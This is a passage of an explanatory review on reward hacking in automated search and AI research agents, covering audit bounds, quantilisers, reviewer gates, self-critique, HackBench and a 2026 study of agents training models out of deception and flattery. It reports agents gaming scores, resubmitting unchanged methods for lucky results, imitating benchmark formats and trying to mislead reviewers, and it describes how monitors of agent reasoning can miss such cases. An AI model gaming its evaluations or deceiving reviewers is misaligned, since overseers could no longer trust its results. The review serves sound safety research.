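- The learner must lose reward when it gets worse. Otherwise it can alternate between a good and a bad model and collect a reward for each recovery. In one test, rewards that ignored setbacks added up to 1.42 while the model had become slightly worse.
- The audit must stay fixed. When the learner was scored on training data it had selected, its apparent progress was about 40 times its progress on the audit.
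- Δ must be small for every model within reach.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. For N models chosen before anyone draws the audit sample, with errors between 0 and 1, a standard result says that with 95% probability

Δ ≤ √(ln(40N)/2n),

where n is the number of audit cases. With 1,000 cases, 2Δ is at most 0.15 for a thousand models and 0.19 for a million, so a larger N costs surprisingly little.

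But N has to include every model the search might have produced, not just those it tested. If each submission returns an exact count out of 1,000, there are 1,001 possible results, and k results can lead the search to as many as 1,001ᵏ different models. After about 70 submissions, the bound on 2Δ exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the audit returns only "pass" or "fail", the bound reaches that point after about 700 submissions. An ordinary search may overfit much more slowly, but this formula can't guarantee that it will.

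Mittal and Gupta tested whether a program could overfit a 200-case audit using only the scores it received. The program made 8,000 queries under each of several rules for releasing scores. The error measure had a maximum of about 4.6, and 2Δ was 1.64.

| What the audit released | Overstatement of progress |
|---|---|
| Exact score on the same cases every time | 3.24 |
| Score on a fresh random subsample | 1.37 |
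| New score only after a clear improvement | 0.00 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 |
| One score | 0.00 |

With exact scores, the attack's overstatement exceeded the 2Δ limit in all 20 runs. Fresh subsamples kept the overstatement below the limit, but at 1.37 it was still a large error. Using at least 3,200 cases also kept it below the limit. The attack was simplified, and a version closer to the full task stayed below the limit.

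For a search that keeps one best candidate, the theorem means that measured improvement can exceed real improvement on the audit by at most twice the largest measurement error. The theorem doesn't show that the audit covers what the designers want. For example, a search for quantum codes could increase the number of encoded qubits, measure that increase perfectly, and still end with useless codes.

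### Stopping early and choosing cautiously

Early stopping limits selection pressure by ending the search before the score diverges too far from the goal. The designer periodically tests the best candidate on held-out data and stops the search when the result no longer improves. Wahi's system gives a warning when the score rises but the held-out result doesn't. In the search for density functionals, such a check might have ended the run near 400 iterations, before the test error grew.

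Early stopping can't help if the score is misleading from the start. An exploit can also appear suddenly between checks, as when one candidate replaced a real compiler with a lookup table. And because the held-out results are noisy, picking the best of 20 checks partly selects for luck, though much less than choosing among thousands of candidates does.

Some designers reduce the influence of extreme scores instead. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that trains a language model to write faster GPU code. It smooths sharp increases in reward and uses a clipping threshold of 1.5, because its designers consider a 1.5-fold speedup over PyTorch already significant. This keeps a single suspicious kernel from dominating training, but it also limits the influence of a real breakthrough.

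*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses pessimistic selection, an alternative to ordinary best-of-n that lowers a candidate's score more when the score is less certain. In the earlier example, one candidate scored 2 with an error variance of 3, and another scored 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives 0.27 and 1.00, so selection now favours the second candidate, the better choice. This method needs a good estimate of uncertainty, but an evaluator that is missing a check can give a wrong score with low estimated uncertainty.

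### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a rule that limits selection pressure even when nobody knows where the score is wrong. It starts with a distribution P that the designers trust, such as the ordinary output of a language model. It then ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the maximum. If several candidates tie at the cut-off, the version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) chooses among them in proportion to their probability under P.

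The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Let h(x) be the harm that candidate x would do, which is zero or more. A quantiliser removes the candidates outside the top fraction and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/q. No candidate's new probability Q(x) can therefore exceed P(x)/q, apart from rounding at the cut-off, where the tie rule keeps the inequality true. It follows that

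expected harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)h(x).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of a random draw from P, so selection can multiply expected harm by at most 1/q, or 100 when q = 1%. The proof does not depend on the score, so this limit holds even if the evaluator ranks the most harmful candidates first.

A practical version draws 1,000 candidates and picks one of the top ten at random. Best-of-n is the special case that always picks the top candidate, so it can multiply harm by up to n. The evaluator with the 100-point fault, which affects one candidate in 1,000, illustrates the difference.

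| Method | Largest possible rise in expected harm | Quality without the fault | Quality with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100-fold | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 100-fold | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 10,000-fold | 2.72 | 1.06 |

All the faulty candidates are in the top 1%, but they make up only a tenth of it, so nine in ten random picks from that group are sound. If the evaluator has no fault, picking this way lowers quality from 2.72 to 1.88.

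*Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is probably safe to eat, even though nobody has examined it. But the designers have to know roughly how harmful the base distribution P is. If one draw in 1,000 from P is catastrophic, a quantiliser with q = 1% allows up to a 10% chance of catastrophe. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the error and choose an acceptable risk, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold.

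The guarantee also weakens quickly in an evolutionary search. If each generation consists of children of the previous generation's top 10%, expected harm can rise tenfold per generation compared with the same process without selection. After five generations, it can be up to 100,000 times higher.

### Reviewers before selection

A reviewer can read a candidate program's code and reject the program even if its score looks fine. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a system called Vesper in which a second agent examines each program after scoring and prevents any it considers hacks from becoming parents.

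Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a unit square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Every run had a budget of 40 million tokens, and the table shows the version in which agents couldn't look up earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Reviewer | Programs | Rejected as hacks | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
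| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without a reviewer, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion. After Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3, this model's best score was the same with or without a reviewer. They conclude that reviewing helped the model, but their results don't show that it led to a better packing. The reviewer also used tokens that could have produced more programs, which may explain the weaker model's lower score. They ran each arrangement only twice, so small differences mean little.

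A simple geometric check would have caught the absurd scores with almost no computation. The total area of the 26 circles can't exceed 1, so their radii can't sum to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. A reviewer is more useful for catching exploits that produce believable scores.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent design tests that other AI systems find difficult, so lower scores for those systems counted as better. Impossible questions would give the best result but make a useless test. In one run, the fifth version of the test had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but a reviewer judged it infeasible. The search went back to the third version and later reached 43.5 with a test that passed every review. However, the agent and its reviewers used the same language model, so the reviewers may have missed the same problems as the agent.

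Reviewing every candidate takes substantial resources, so the system in *CUDA-L1* calls its reviewer only after a large jump in reward. This means it can miss exploits that raise the reward gradually. When the system calls the reviewer, it also provides the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks.

A reviewer is another evaluator, so a search can find its mistakes too. A reviewer that catches 90 of every 100 distinct hacks still misses ten, and one may be enough to take over the population. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are hacks and this reviewer also flags 5% of the legitimate ones, it flags 18 hacks and 49 legitimate candidates. Losing 49 ordinary candidates does little harm, but the reviewer may also flag a real breakthrough because it is unusual.

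Wahi found that a language model could interpret faulty code correctly and still rate it highly. The model gave one software library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. Revising the rating guide four times did not improve exact agreement with the reference ratings. Making the model give its reasons before its rating raised agreement from 43% to 52%, though another model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

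Wahi's system therefore lets fixed rules overrule the reviewer, but never the reverse. Over about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals under these rules. That count is weak evidence of how much the rules prevented, because six were just drops in the pass rate, and the total includes the empty rating guide, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught.

### Asking the agent to criticise itself

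An agent can also review its own work. In the KernelBench and ALE-Bench study, Zhao and colleagues sometimes showed the agent its search history and asked whether it was exploiting the public evaluation. If it said yes, later prompts included the warning, but the evaluation didn't change. They tried this after a randomly chosen 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and also after significant improvements in the public score.

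| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a significant improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the self-critique settings cut the KernelBench rate by 17 and 19 points. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should work when 10% and 20% don't, so part of that gain may be chance. Reviewing after improvements makes more sense in principle, but it raised the ALE-Bench rate by about 21 points. Self-critique doesn't remove the incentive, since the search still selects the highest public score.

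### Finding the hack in a long record

*Aligning Autoresearch* also includes HackBench, which tests whether a language model can find hacks in the records of AI research agents. Its 169 records have a median of 264 commands each, and typically only one command is part of a hack. The hacks in 41 records occurred naturally. In the other 128, a language model inserted a hack and adjusted the later output to match. The researchers used inserted hacks partly because agents rarely hacked when told not to.

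The reviewer has to name the exact commands. Precision is the share of the commands it names that belong to a hack, recall is the share of the hack's commands that it finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

If a hack consists of two commands and the reviewer names four, including those two, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, averaged 69.68% precision, 72.64% recall and an F1 of 64.88%. Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each record before averaging, so it is lower than the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. Muse Wonder came second with an F1 of 61.47%, and all the others were below 53%.

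These results don't directly measure how well a reviewer would work as a gate. A gate only has to decide whether a candidate is a hack, which is easier than finding every command involved. But every HackBench record contains a hack, so it can't measure how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent.

### Anthropic's August 2026 study

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) combined most of these safeguards. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods that each ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

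Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score on benchmark b was the closed fraction:

closed(b) = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline).

The baseline is the untrained model's result, and the optimum is the benchmark's maximum of 1. The formula has the same form as performance gap recovered, but its target is a perfect result, which no method can exceed.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. A comparison of three methods on three benchmarks shows why the geometric mean differs from an ordinary average.

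| Closed fractions | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The geometric mean of the first method is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1. The arithmetic mean ranks this method first, but the geometric mean ranks it below the one that improves all three benchmarks. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline. The agents also saw the separate fractions, so a zero didn't hide progress elsewhere. One weakness of the geometric mean is that luck matters more when a fraction is small. If two fractions are 0.9, raising the third from 0.01 to 0.08 doubles the overall score.

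A capability gate checked each trained model's knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, the gate could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered instruction-following in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The search may have moved towards the largest losses the gate would miss, much as molecule searches moved to the size limit.

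Several other safeguards surrounded the score:

- A reviewer read the code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model.
- Another reviewer checked that the code matched a written description, which the agent had to finish before seeing any results.
- The agents submitted trained models instead of answers, and never saw the benchmark questions.
- The operating system kept a further benchmark hidden from them.

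The share of the gap that the agents closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is typically the best of about 150 noisy scores.

The transfer results are stronger evidence. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods for each behaviour, which made it a validation set. The gains persisted when they tested the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The real test was Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour, because nobody had used it to choose the methods. The methods did better than the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison.

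After the runs, a monitor read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the benchmarks' format in the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

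The true rate could be higher. On HackBench, Opus 4.8 had an F1 of only 52.47%, although that task is harder than deciding whether a run contains cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because the agent was optimising its Petri results directly, they were no longer independent evidence.

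The study can't show which safeguard was responsible for its success, because the main runs used them all. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, but mostly parts that helped the agents search. Removing the shared forum lowered the result for flattery from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%, with a single run in each case. They also found that gains from optimising just one benchmark didn't carry over, which suggests that using several mattered. They report no comparable tests without the geometric mean, the capability gate or the code reviewers.

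Factors other than the safeguards may also have helped. All ten behaviours already had usable benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents in the weak-to-strong study found many more ways to cheat, but they had a different task and ran on an earlier model, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the safeguards either.
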